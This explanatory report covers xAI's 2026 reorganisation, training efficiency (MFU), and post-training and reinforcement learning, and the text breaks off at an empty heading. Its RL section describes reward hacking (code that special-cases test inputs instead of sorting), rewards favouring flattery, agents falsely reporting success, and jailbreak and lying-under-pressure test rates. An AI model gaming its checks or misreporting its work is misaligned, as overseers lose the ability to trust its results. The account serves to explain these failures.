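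Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* reports that Grok Main and Grok Voice went to the product team under Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, who had joined from Cursor the month before. Grok Main is the model behind xAI's best-known product. Madaan's work had reached users directly in February, but from April his team's users were mostly other xAI engineers.

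The appointment could still count as a promotion, because a team that owns the shared tools can affect every model the company trains, including those for code and video, while the Grok Main team had one product line. Nicolls wanted xAI to catch up quickly, so he may well have seen the tools as the more urgent problem.

Nicolls gave responsibilities close to Madaan's to people from SpaceX. Daniel Dueri took compute infrastructure, Matt Monson took data, and Jake Palmer took physical infrastructure. Madaan's post was therefore narrower than the words "infrastructure" and "data pipelines" suggest. Business Insider gave no team sizes or pay for either of his jobs, and Nicolls wrote that xAI was still working on titles that better described people's work, so it is safer to call the move a reassignment. Madaan went from running a flagship product to running an internal service, and whether he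 gained or lost standing depends on how much of xAI's engineering went through his team.

### What a model factory does

Business Insider paraphrased the memo's description of Madaan's area as infrastructure, data pipelines and workflows, and nothing more detailed from the memo is public. With Monson leading data and Dueri leading compute, Madaan's team most likely built the software that connects the two. This inference is based on how such teams generally work at AI companies, and xAI may have divided the tasks differently.

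Suppose a pre-training researcher has a new filter that removes poorly written web pages, and wants to know whether it makes the model better.

#### Data pipelines and experiment tracking

The filter has to run over billions of pages, which takes thousands of machines and software that restarts the work of any machine that fails. The pipeline stores the result as a new version of the dataset and keeps the old one. If someone changes both the filter and the deduplication step under the same version name, nobody can tell later which change helped.

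Experiment tracking does the same for training runs. The software records each run's code and data versions, settings, random starting values and results. A researcher who can't find out exactly how a good result came about may have to pay for more training to reproduce it.

#### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training so that engineers can restart from it after a fault. In a common setup, each parameter takes about 14 bytes: 2 for the working copy and 12 for a more precise copy and the running averages that guide each update. A model with 1.8 trillion parameters needs about 25 terabytes per checkpoint, and thousands of chips have to write it at the same time.

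Saving too rarely wastes work when something breaks, and saving too often wastes time on the saving itself. A standard approximation for the best interval is

interval ≈ √(2 × time to save × average time between faults)

If a save takes 1 minute and a fault stops the run every 6 hours on average, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 360), or about 27 minutes. The run then loses roughly 7% of its time to saving and repeated work, not counting restart time. If better tools cut the save to 10 seconds, the loss falls to about 3%. On a run that uses 100,000 chips, that improvement is equivalent to adding several thousand chips.

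#### Evaluation

The researcher now has two small models, one trained with the filter and one without, and needs to know which is better. An evaluation system runs both through the same tests under the same conditions. It also has to show how much of a difference could be luck. On a test of 500 questions where a model gets about 60% right, the standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

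The standard error of the difference between two such models is about 3.1 points if their errors are independent. A gain of 2 points from the new filter could easily be due to chance, and a team that adopts every change with a gain that small will keep some that do nothing. Testing on more questions helps, as does comparing the two models question by question.

Madaan had encountered a version of this problem in his own research, where bad feedback caused most of the Self-Refine loop's failures. A company that improves its models by building, testing and revising them depends on its tests as the loop depends on its feedback.

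#### Repeatable workflows

The word "factory" probably refers mainly to the repeatable workflow. In a research group, one engineer may know the dozen manual steps that turn a dataset into a tested model. A repeatable workflow puts those steps into software, so anyone can run them with a new filter and get back a trained model with its test results. It also makes handovers easier, because the post-training team gets a model in a known format with a record of how it was made.

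xAI hadn't always had such systems in place. ZenML's *Building Production Video Generation and World Models at Scale* (2025), a software vendor's summary, describes an xAI team that built image and video generation in three months without existing infrastructure, data pipelines or trained models. Building everything from scratch can be quick for one team. If every team does it, the company ends up maintaining several versions of the same tools, and a shared factory would be a natural remedy. This is an inference from how the job sounds, and Nicolls may have had other reasons.

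### "Embarrassingly low" training performance

Nicolls also complained in the memo that the training performance of xAI's computing was "embarrassingly low". According to Business Insider, the company planned to improve it significantly within two months.

Engineers usually express this kind of performance as model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the useful training arithmetic a system does per second as a share of the chips' theoretical maximum:

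MFU = (6 × N × tokens per second) / (number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip)

N is again the number of active parameters, and the 6 comes from the estimate of training compute for Chaplot's team. The formula counts only the arithmetic that training requires. If a chip repeats a calculation to save memory, or redoes work after a fault, the extra work doesn't raise MFU.

Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information later reported that xAI's MFU had been around 11% in recent weeks, on a fleet of about 500,000 Nvidia chips, citing a person who had seen the data in an internal memo. She identified it as the memo that Business Insider had reported on earlier. A researcher at a rival company told Palazzolo that most of xAI's competitors find it difficult to get past 40%, but called 11% appallingly low.

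The illustrative training run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP shows what is at stake. An Nvidia H100 chip can in theory do about 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. For 100,000 of them:

Peak speed = 100,000 × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 9.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

Time at 100% MFU = 6 × 10²⁵ / (9.9 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 607,000 seconds, or about 7 days

Dividing by the MFU gives a realistic duration.

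| MFU | Tokens per second | Length of run | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 3.6 million | 64 days | 153 million |
| 40% | 13.2 million | 18 days | 42 million |
| 50% | 16.5 million | 14 days | 34 million |

At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $306 million at 11% and $84 million at 40%. For a company trying to catch up, the delay may matter more than the money. A rival at 40% could finish one such run, study the result and complete two more before xAI finished its first.

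#### Where the speed goes

Much of the loss comes from chips waiting for one another. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers often split its layers into stages and put each stage on a different group of chips. Data passes through the stages like a car on an assembly line. The last group has nothing to do until the first data arrives, and the first group has nothing to do while the last data works its way out. In a simple arrangement with p stages and m small batches of data per update, the idle share is

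(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

With 16 stages and 32 small batches, the chips are idle 32% of the time. With 128 small batches, this falls to about 10%.

Mixtures of experts add a difficulty because each expert processes only some of the tokens. Costello (2026), in *xAI and 10X Training*, explains that the chips multiply matrices efficiently only if each expert gets at least about 256 tokens at a time. If 1 token in 32 goes to a given expert, the system has to gather 256 × 32, or 8,192, tokens to reach that minimum. This requires sending data between chips, which is slow. A summary of The Information's report, *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (2026), also mentions limited bandwidth and network delays when tens of thousands of chips have to synchronize.

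Engineers can reduce both problems by training on more text per update, but this can make MFU a misleading target. Beyond a certain batch size, extra text barely improves what the model learns from each update. Suppose a team raises MFU from 30% to 40% with bigger batches, but the model then needs 1.6 times as many tokens to reach the same loss. The run takes 20% longer despite the higher MFU. Costello, whose company sells training software, thinks Meta wasted most of its computing on Llama 3 in this way.

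### Did xAI use only 11% of its chips?

The 11% figure spread quickly, often in a distorted form. In *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, Mujtaba treats it as the share of the fleet that xAI was able to use, or about 60,000 chips. But MFU doesn't measure how many chips are switched on. All 550,000 could have been working on a training job at 11% MFU, because a chip that spends most of each second waiting for data from other chips is still in use.

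The conversion to 60,000 chips is correct only for chips that run at their theoretical maximum, which no company achieves in training. At an MFU of 40%, about 151,000 chips would do the same work as 550,000 at 11%. That comparison is a fairer measure of xAI's problem, which is still serious.

Mujtaba compares xAI with Meta at 43% and Google at 46%, and the headline describes these percentages as results for the companies' fleets. They match the figures Meta published for training Llama 3 and Google published for training PaLM, so they probably come from individual training runs on older systems. A company's best-known run is likely to do better than its average.

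It's less clear what xAI's own 11% covers. Palazzolo attributes low utilization partly to "bursty" training, in which researchers use many chips at once and then pause to study the results. Such pauses would lower a fleet-wide average but not the MFU of a run in progress. If the 11% is a fleet average, individual runs may have been considerably more efficient, but if it comes from large training runs, the software was very slow. The figure also depends on which peak speed is used, because Nvidia advertises higher speeds for less precise number formats, and using one of those as the maximum can halve the result.

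#### The 50% target

Mujtaba also reports that xAI was aiming for 50%, but gives no date. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, attributes the target to Nicolls's memo and says the deadline was the next few months. Business Insider, which saw the memo, mentions the two-month plan but no percentage, so the 50% figure has weaker support than the promise to improve.

If the target is real, it was very ambitious. xAI would have had to more than quadruple its MFU and overtake competitors who, according to the researcher Palazzolo spoke to, mostly struggle to pass 40%. The early gains are usually the easiest, since a system at 11% probably has some large faults that engineers can fix. Getting from 40% to 50% takes many small improvements.

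#### Whose problem was it?

Nicolls did not blame Madaan for the shortfall. Business Insider links the complaint to the compute team, and the memo put compute infrastructure under Dueri, who was also SpaceX's director of software engineering. Madaan had been in charge of Grok's main model and voice for the previous two months, and nothing public connects him with the clusters' efficiency.

His new team could still affect it, because slow data pipelines leave chips waiting for text and poor checkpoint tools lengthen every interruption. Chaplot's choices mattered too, since the number and size of a model's experts influence how well it runs on the hardware. Dueri would have needed both to cooperate to get near 50%.

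#### Later figures

In May, Musk posted that SpaceX had almost finished the first version of its own training software, written in the programming language C for a cluster of 220,000 newer Nvidia chips. He said that for large runs it could be "over an order of magnitude" faster than JAX, Google's software framework. Costello, who quotes the post, infers that the existing system's MFU was below 8%, because even the best software reaches only about 80% of the theoretical peak.

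If Musk's estimate is taken literally, a tenfold improvement on 11% would be 110%, which is impossible on the same chips with the same number format. Either xAI's large runs were below 11%, or Musk was exaggerating or comparing different things. gentic.news' *xAI Drops JAX, Builds Custom C Training Framework After <10% MFU* supports the first explanation and credits SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. The page is AI-generated, so its claim needs confirmation. Both figures describe the old software, and neither source gives an MFU for its replacement.

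## Who is Aditya Gupta, and what do post-training and reinforcement learning involve?

Less is publicly known about Aditya Gupta than about the other two. Chaplot announced his own arrival at xAI, and Madaan had already run Grok's main model. Business Insider reports only Gupta's new job as head of post-training and reinforcement learning (RL). Any other details have to come from one news article, a bibliography, a hiring post and the papers he wrote before joining xAI.

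### From IIT Guwahati to xAI

According to Kanchwala, Gupta has a bachelor's degree in mathematics and computing from IIT Guwahati and a master's in computer science from the University of Texas at Austin. He was a software engineer at Google from July 2019 to May 2023, working on language understanding for Google Assistant and Bard. He then spent about a year and a half at Essential AI, a San Francisco startup, before joining xAI in January 2025.

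DBLP, a computer science bibliography, distinguishes 13 researchers named Aditya Gupta. The page for *Aditya Gupta 0001* lists affiliations with IIT Guwahati, Texas, Google, Essential AI and xAI, which match Kanchwala's account, so the papers on it are almost certainly the xAI appointee's. They include AutoMix, the system Madaan helped design for passing hard questions to a more expensive model. Gupta and Madaan also co-wrote a second paper from October 2023, on whether language models can reason about what other people think. Two of Nicolls's three appointees had therefore worked together before either joined xAI.

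Gupta's early research was about how well models follow ordinary language. A reader of a recipe, for instance, knows that "the mixture" contains the eggs from two steps earlier. Gupta and Durrett (2019) found in *Effective Use of Transformer Networks for Entity Tracking* that the usual ways of applying pre-trained models to this kind of tracking did worse than simple baselines. Rearranging the input to focus on one ingredient at a time gave the best results yet, but the models still relied mostly on shallow clues in the text.

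At Google, Gupta worked on speech that changes direction mid-sentence. For *Disfl-QA*, Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2021) had people rewrite existing questions about Wikipedia passages to include the kind of false starts that speakers make. One question became "In what country is Norse found no wait Normandy not Norse?" Google's T5 model answered Denmark, where some of the Norse raiders in the passage came from. Gupta and Upadhyay (2021) reported in *Two New Datasets for Conversational NLP* that the model's score for how closely its answers matched the correct ones fell from 89.6 out of 100 on the original questions to 61.6 on the altered ones. Training on questions altered by hand helped.

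The same post presents TimeDial, a test of common sense about time. In one dialogue, the speakers aren't yet late for a three o'clock meeting, and the model has to fill in the current time. T5 chose half past three. People scored 97.8% on the test and the best model 73.0%.

These are small studies of models that are now very old, but they show Gupta finding a specific weakness in a conversational system and building data to fix it, which is much of the work in post-training. DBLP lists nothing by him after the 2024 conference version of AutoMix, so his published research doesn't cover his time at xAI.

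The best evidence of what Gupta did at xAI before the memo is a hiring post from the summer of 2025. The American Bazaar reported that he advertised on X for "researchers and engineers" to expand xAI's RL environments "with user feedback and preference in the loop". An RL environment is a task together with the tools a model may use and a way to score the result. The post made news because Musk replied that xAI was abolishing the word "researcher", which he called a relic of academia. Gupta then posted a correction saying he wanted "solid engineers". He was already recruiting for this kind of work the year before Nicolls put him in charge of it, though no source gives his earlier title.

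### From text predictor to assistant

#### Supervised examples

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which engineers train the model on sample prompts with prepared answers. SFT uses the same next-token loss as pre-training, but normally counts only the answer's tokens. According to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), engineers mainly use SFT to put responses in a user-friendly format.

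SFT trains a model to imitate examples, so the model can be only about as good as those examples. Good examples are also expensive when experts have to write them. People can pick the better of two answers much faster than they can write one.

#### Preferences and the reward model

That judgment is the raw material for the next step. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person or another model picks the better one. Engineers use many such choices to train a reward model, a separate network that reads a request and an answer and gives the answer a score. A standard formula links the scores to the choices:

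P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Training widens the gap between the scores a little when a person chooses A and narrows it when a person chooses B. The finished reward model can score millions of answers that no person has read.

Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the pairs. This training makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a copy of the model from before this step.

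#### RL with a penalty for drifting

With a reward model in place, the language model can learn from its own answers. Engineers train it to maximize

J = average of [ r(x, y) − β × ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

The average is over many requests x and the answers y that the model writes to them. The reward is r(x, y), π(y|x) is the probability the current model gives the answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability given by a frozen copy of the model made before RL began. The logarithm grows as the answer becomes more likely than it was at the start, and β sets how large the penalty for that is. Averaged over the model's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

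Suppose β is 0.2, and the reward model gives 2.5 to a flattering answer and 2.0 to a plain one. RL has made the flattering answer 100 times as likely as it was in the starting model, and the plain one twice as likely:

Flattering: 2.5 − 0.2 × ln 100 ≈ 1.58

Plain: 2.0 − 0.2 × ln 2 ≈ 1.86

The plain answer now scores higher. The penalty is useful because the reward model learned from answers similar to the starting model's, and its scores become less reliable as new answers differ more from those. The penalty also helps the model keep skills that the reward doesn't measure.

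Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual name for this whole sequence, from the human choices to the RL.

#### Rewards that need no opinion

For some tasks, a program can work out the reward by comparing a math answer with the known solution or running code to see whether it passes its tests. The Information points out that RL has historically worked best in games such as chess and Go, where the winner is obvious. Checking a model's design for a fusion reactor can be extremely hard.

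Flattery is less likely to earn a checkable reward, but that kind of reward covers only what someone has written a check for. A learned reward can cover tone, clarity and tact, but it is a guess about what people would prefer. Developers increasingly use a third option, in which a reasoning model grades the answer against written criteria, sometimes using tools. This grader can assess work that no simple test could, such as a legal memo, but it can also make mistakes or be fooled.

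### Eight attempts at one problem

Take a math problem with a known answer. The model tries it eight times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ, and gets it right twice. Correct attempts earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. One common method turns each reward rᵢ into a relative score, called an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

The mean is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A correct attempt scores 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and a wrong one scores −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight scores add up to zero.

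Training then changes the parameters to make each token in the two correct attempts more likely and each token in the six wrong ones less likely, giving each correct attempt three times the weight of each wrong one. A single update changes little, and many methods also limit how far it can move any probability. Over thousands of problems, habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking a calculation, become more common.

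The method is crude because every token in an attempt gets the same score. If a correct attempt contains a mistake that the model later fixed, the update also makes that mistake slightly more likely. This effect tends to average out, since mistakes appear more often in failed attempts.

The scores also depend on how hard the problem is for the model:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Score of a correct attempt | Score of a wrong attempt |
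|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight attempts get the same reward, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from them. All eight attempts fail in 85% of groups for a problem that the model solves 2% of the time, and all eight succeed in 66% of groups for one that it solves 95% of the time. Problems that were useful one month may be too easy the next, so an RL team constantly needs harder ones.

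DeepSeek made this way of scoring widely known by using it for its R1 reasoning model. xAI doesn't appear to have named its own algorithm.

### When the reward is wrong

Now suppose the problem is to write a function that sorts a list, and the reward is 1 if the function passes three tests. Two of the eight attempts pass. One sorts the list, while the other checks for the three test inputs and returns the expected outputs without sorting. Both score +1.73, because the reward depends only on passing the tests.

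If the trick is easier to produce than a real solution, it will become more common with each round. Eventually all eight attempts may pass by cheating, which engineers call reward hacking. Their scores are then all zero, so nothing in the training pushes the model back towards sorting.

Learned rewards have their own loopholes. If the people who compare answers tend to pick the longer or more flattering one, the reward model learns that preference and RL amplifies it. The penalty for drifting slows this but doesn't correct the reward.

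A measurement can fail to track what it is meant to measure, even when nobody is cheating. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) describes a test in which engineers asked an early version of the model to make its own chat service faster. The model worked through 297 possible changes in five hours and discarded those that didn't measurably speed up the complete system. Several of the discarded changes had passed microbenchmarks, which are speed tests of a small piece of code. An RL run that used the microbenchmarks as its reward would have favored those useless changes. Of the seven changes the model submitted, three went into service, and together they made the model about 1.5% faster at generating text and 3.1% faster at processing prompts.

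The company's engineers regularly deal with reward hacking. The card describes an internal test built from their common everyday tasks, and the first one listed is diagnosing reward hacking in training runs. Grok 4.6 scored 61.1% on the test overall.

An agent may also learn to report success without achieving it, if the grader relies on the report. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) includes a test that compares an agent's report of its work with the actual state of the files. Grok 4.5's reports were fully true 84% of the time, compared with 59% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. SpaceXAI designed the test and ran it on its own model, so the comparison needs some caution. The test also can't show whether RL caused the false reports, since a model can learn to make them from its other training.

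### What xAI has disclosed about its method

#### Grok 4 and Grok 4.1

xAI made its best-known statement about RL in July 2025, when it said it had spent ten times as much computing power on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. The Information took this as further evidence that AI companies were getting more of their improvement from post-training. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* adds that the RL trained Grok 4's step-by-step reasoning, and that xAI also trained the model to use certain tools, which it hadn't done with Grok 3. xAI had not published a model card or explained how it built the system.

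The tenfold figure is hard to interpret without knowing the starting point. If the rest of Grok 3's training compute stayed the same, a tenfold increase in RL compute would raise RL's share to about 9% if it had started at 1%, or to about 34% if it had started at 5%.

RL uses so much computation because the model has to write its own training material. If each of the eight attempts is 10,000 tokens long, the model writes 80,000 tokens and gets eight rewards, whereas 80,000 tokens of pre-training text contain 80,000 right answers, one for each token.

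Dustin Tran gave a fuller account on X in November 2025, when xAI released Grok 4.1. He had left Google for xAI about three months earlier and has since left xAI. He wrote that a team of about a dozen people had overhauled the RL method over the past few months. The new method used users' preferences in real conversations and what he called agentic reward models, which apply strong reasoning abilities to grading.

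Tran also wrote that the team had increased RL tenfold from a "pretraining-like scale" in Grok 4, but he soon corrected this to say that only post-training RL had grown that much. His first version implied an RL run about ten times the size of a pre-training run, which would have been extraordinary. In the corrected version, he was probably referring to the RL that shapes conversation, not the RL that trains reasoning.

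He was proudest of the mode in which Grok answers without reasoning first. Turning reasoning off cut the average output from about 2,300 tokens to 850, and the model still ranked second on LMArena, a website where users vote between pairs of anonymous answers. The ranking was a success, but LMArena measures how much users like the answers, which is close to what the team had trained for, and is a weaker measure of whether the answers are correct.

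These figures were five to nine months old at the time of the April memo and describe models that xAI has since replaced. They are useful mainly for showing that the operation Gupta took over was small and relied heavily on user feedback and automated graders.

#### Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.7

In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* recorded that xAI had disclosed nothing about how it acquired its training data. xAI's 2026 model cards give more detail. The Grok 4.5 card, from July, mentions SFT followed by RL on "human and synthetic reward signals", meaning both people and software provided the scores.

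According to the Grok 4.6 card, published in August, Grok 4.5 models generated the supervised examples, at different levels of reasoning effort and in different software setups, on tasks from science, programming and office work. Other models then screened out the faulty examples. This avoids the cost of having experts write every example, but a mistake that Grok 4.5 often makes may remain if the screening models make it too.

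The RL for Grok 4.6 covered office work, general coding and three kinds of specialized environment: making low-level chip code faster, building websites, and computer-aided design. Software can calculate the reward for chip code. In a related internal test, for example, the model's code has to run, match the output of a reference program and be faster than that program. A website has to look right as well as work, so its reward probably needs a grader too.

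Grok 4.7 followed in September. Deutscher (2026) reports in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* that its RL tasks were harder than its predecessor's and that the model spent longer on them. The harder tasks fit the arithmetic of the eight attempts, since a stronger model learns little from problems it can already solve. But Grok 4.7 also had a new base model, so outsiders can't tell how much of its improvement came from RL.

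None of these sources gives the amount of compute, the size of the drift penalty, or the balance between human and automated rewards.

### How Gupta's job differed from Li's and Tran's

The memo assigned post-training and RL in general to Gupta, and post-training for Grok Code, the company's coding product, to Beibin Li, who had worked at Microsoft and Meta. Xuhui Jia, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Yukun Zhu led training for images and video.

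Gupta's and Li's work must have overlapped, because programming is one of the best sources of checkable rewards and practice at it may help a model reason about other things. "Reinforcement learning" appears only in Gupta's job, so he may have controlled the shared methods while Li applied them to code, but Nicolls could equally have meant the two teams to work separately. By July the division must have been harder to maintain, because Grok 4.5 was both the company's leading general model and the default in its coding agent.

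Gupta depended on other teams for much of his material. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reports that a separate human data team included hundreds of experts who trained Grok in subjects from finance to science. In June, Jack Garabedian, an engineer from SpaceX's Starlink satellite service, took over this team from Diego Pasini. The team seems to have supplied the human expertise, while Gupta's engineers decided how to use it, although the headline calls the human data team the one that trains Grok. An undated xAI advertisement mentions an RL infrastructure team that builds the software for all RL runs. That team could have belonged to Gupta, Madaan or the compute group.

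xAI advertised for post-training and RL engineers on April 29, three weeks after Business Insider reported on the memo. Their work would include reward models, RLHF and DPO, along with RL to improve reasoning and truthfulness. The top salary was $600,000, compared with $440,000 in the company's pre-training advertisement. A later one, SpaceX's *Model Engineer, Post-Training & RL*, adds the design of graders and the prevention of reward hacking to the list of duties.

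Tran's position is harder to establish. He spoke publicly for the post-training team, recruited for it and promised to fight for good pay for new hires, which suggests a senior role. But he doesn't give his title in his posts, and he doesn't appear in Business Insider's account of the memo. Gupta may have replaced him, or the two may have run different parts of the work. Their interests overlapped, because Gupta was hiring people to build user preferences into RL shortly before Tran's team used those preferences for Grok 4.1.

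### Who was responsible for safety?

Post-training also teaches a model what to refuse. Engineers include refusals among the supervised examples, and during RL they reward the model for declining harmful requests. They also have to include harmless requests and reward the model for answering them. Otherwise, it could get the highest reward by refusing everything, which would make it useless as an assistant. Tran listed "fewer unnecessary guardrails" among Grok 4.1's improvements, so his team evidently considered excessive refusals a problem.

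The Grok 4.6 card describes refusal as a system with several layers. SFT and RL train the model itself to decline requests that show clear intent to cause severe harm. Instructions that the company adds to each conversation steer it further, and on some products separate filters block topics such as biological weapons. The card compares Grok 4.6 with Grok 4.5 on several tests, in which a lower figure is better:

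| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Helps with harmful requests | 1.10% | 0.93% |
| Gives in to standard jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| Gives in to StrongREJECT, a published set of harmful prompts | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Fails to handle self-harm conversations properly | 0.50% | 0.84% |
| Lies under pressure | 0.67% | 1.90% |

SpaceXAI says Grok 4.6 generally refuses more reliably, and the first two rows support this. Results in the other three got worse, although the rates are still low. The company ran most of these tests itself, and the refusal figures may reflect the filters and added instructions as well as the training, so the results aren't a good way to judge the work of Gupta's team.

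Nolan (2026) reported in *X-odus* that xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba had led research and safety efforts until he announced his departure in February. Business Insider's account of the April memo does not name anyone to lead safety efforts.

xAI may still have had a safety lead. The memo was about engineering teams, so that person may have worked in another department that Nicolls didn't change, or the journalist who summarized the memo may have left them out. Gupta may not have inherited Ba's safety duties, either. Business Insider describes post-training as the stage in which a model is "aligned with human preferences", but that is a general explanation of the term, and a preference for polite or useful answers is different from a policy on weapons. Gupta's team probably trained at least some of Grok's refusals, whoever decided what the model should refuse.

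Dan Hendrycks, a director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, was advising xAI on safety in July 2025, according to Fortune (2025). He denied that the company had released Grok 4 without safety testing and said it had run tests for dangerous capabilities, but he didn't give the results. He was an outside adviser, not a head of safety, and this was nine months before the memo.

SpaceXAI was clearly testing its models for safety by August 2026. The Grok 4.6 model card compares the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry with thresholds in a company risk framework, and the company gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version to test for hacking ability. The card doesn't name the person who decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Ideally, that person would not be the head of post-training, who would be judging his own team's work under pressure to catch up with competitors.

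## How did the appointments fit Musk's plan to rebuild xAI?

Musk doesn't seem to have published a plan for rebuilding xAI, but his posts, a recorded staff meeting and reports of whom he hired and dismissed roughly show what he intended. xAI reorganized twice in eight weeks. In February, Musk divided the company by product and put co-founders in charge of three of the four areas. By April, every co-founder except Musk had left, and Nicolls divided model development by stage, with Chaplot, Madaan and Gupta taking one stage each.

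### Four areas and four leaders

On February 11, nine days after announcing xAI's sale to SpaceX, Musk presented the first new structure at an all-hands meeting. Reuters' *Musk reorganizes xAI after SpaceX merger and ahead of blockbuster IPO* (2026) lists four leaders. Madaan was to run Grok's main model and voice features. Manuel Kroiss got coding models and machine learning infrastructure, Guodong Zhang got the image and video product Grok Imagine, and Toby Pohlen got Macrohard, a project to automate the work of whole companies with AI agents. Madaan was the only one of the four who wasn't a co-founder.

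Musk's stated reason was speed. He told staff, "What matters is velocity and acceleration," according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). xAI was behind its rivals in public use. January figures from the analytics firm Similarweb, cited by Reuters, put Grok's website at 3.4% of chatbot traffic, compared with 64.5% for ChatGPT and 21.5% for Google's Gemini. Those figures cover visits to Grok.com, so they probably miss people who use Grok inside X.

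Executives at the meeting described coding as a priority, and Musk expected Grok Code to be "state of the art" within two to three months, between mid-April and mid-May. Business Insider reported Nicolls's "clearly behind" comment on April 8, a few days before that period began.

Three of the four leaders Musk had named left much sooner, and only Madaan remained at the end of March. An organization chart by Wayt, updated on February 27, still showed that Zhang and Pohlen had taken on bigger roles. Pohlen had left by mid-March. Zhang announced his departure on March 12, 29 days after the meeting, and Kroiss was gone by the end of the month.

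### The co-founders' departures

Musk started xAI with 11 co-founders. Three left before 2026 and the other eight in the first three months of the year.

| Co-founder | Left | Role, where reported |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | 2024 or 2025 | – |
| Igor Babuschkin | 2024 or 2025 | Chief engineer |
| Christian Szegedy | February 2025 | – |
| Greg Yang | January or early February 2026 | – |
| Tony Wu | February 9, 2026 | Led the reasoning team |
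| Jimmy Ba | February 10, 2026 | Led research and safety |
| Toby Pohlen | Late February or early March 2026 | Led Macrohard |
| Zihang Dai | Early March 2026 | – |
| Guodong Zhang | March 12, 2026 | Led Grok Imagine |
| Manuel Kroiss | March 2026 | Led coding and pre-training |
| Ross Nordeen | March 27, 2026 | Musk's "right-hand operator" |

Some of these dates are approximate, and a few are the dates when exits were announced. The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) dates Wu's announcement to February 10. But *Elon Musk reorgs xAI amid talent X-odus* (Oreskovic, 2026) says Ba announced his exit on Tuesday, February 10, one day after another co-founder, so February 9 is more likely for Wu. Yang's date is inferred from Business Insider's count of eight exits since January.

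The people who left had been doing some of the work that Nicolls assigned in April. The Next Web reported that Kroiss led the pre-training team, while Business Insider reported that he led Grok Code. Both may be right, since Reuters reported that he was also responsible for infrastructure. If he ran pre-training, Chaplot took over a co-founder's job after overlapping with him for two weeks at most. Gupta's post may also have included some of Wu's former work, because xAI had trained Grok 4 to reason with reinforcement learning, but no report describes Gupta as Wu's successor.

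Musk explained the early exits at the February meeting by saying that some people are "better suited for the early stages of a company" than for the later ones. This is often true of startups, and it could apply to Wu and Ba, who had both just resigned. It doesn't explain why Kroiss, Zhang and Pohlen left, because Musk gave them three of the four top jobs in the later-stage company that same day. Either he misjudged all three, or something changed in the next few weeks.

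It also isn't clear how many of the exits were voluntary. Wu and Ba announced their own resignations, though Ba's reportedly followed tensions over demands to improve the models. On the day of the meeting, Musk posted that the reorganization had "unfortunately required parting ways with some people" (reproduced in Finviz's *Elon Musk Addresses xAI Exodus, Announces Reorganization*, 2026). The Financial Times later reported that Zhang told colleagues he was leaving after Musk relieved him of his main duties.

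### "Not built right first time around"

In February, Musk had described the reorganization as a result of growth, saying xAI had "reached a certain scale". On March 12, the day Zhang announced his departure, Musk gave a much harsher account, writing on X that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations up. Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reports the statement, and Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that Musk compared the process to an earlier one at Tesla.

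The immediate cause of the rebuild was xAI's coding product. Ars Technica's *Staff complain that xAI is flailing because of constant upheaval* (2026) reports that Musk, frustrated with the product, ordered another round of job cuts and sent "fixers" from SpaceX and Tesla to audit the company. The Sun Daily's *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters* (2026), which relays the Financial Times's account, says these auditors dismissed several employees whose work they considered inadequate. An experienced SpaceX engineer can probably tell whether software is reliable, but an outsider would find it much harder to judge a researcher whose experiments have failed, since most experiments fail even on good teams.

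Musk also pushed back the date for catching up. Gizmodo's *Ahead of the SpaceX IPO, xAI Has Now Shed All 11* reports that he told a conference in March that xAI should overtake its competitors on coding by the middle of the year. A month earlier, he had expected xAI to be in the lead by mid-May at the latest.

Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in mid-March that xAI had paused its Macrohard project after Pohlen left. Musk moved Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, to restart it, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Rebuilding xAI Amid High Employee Turnover, Founder Departures*. By the time of the April memo, xAI had shed dozens of employees, and Business Insider mentions cuts to the Imagine and Macrohard teams.

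#### Whom Musk hired

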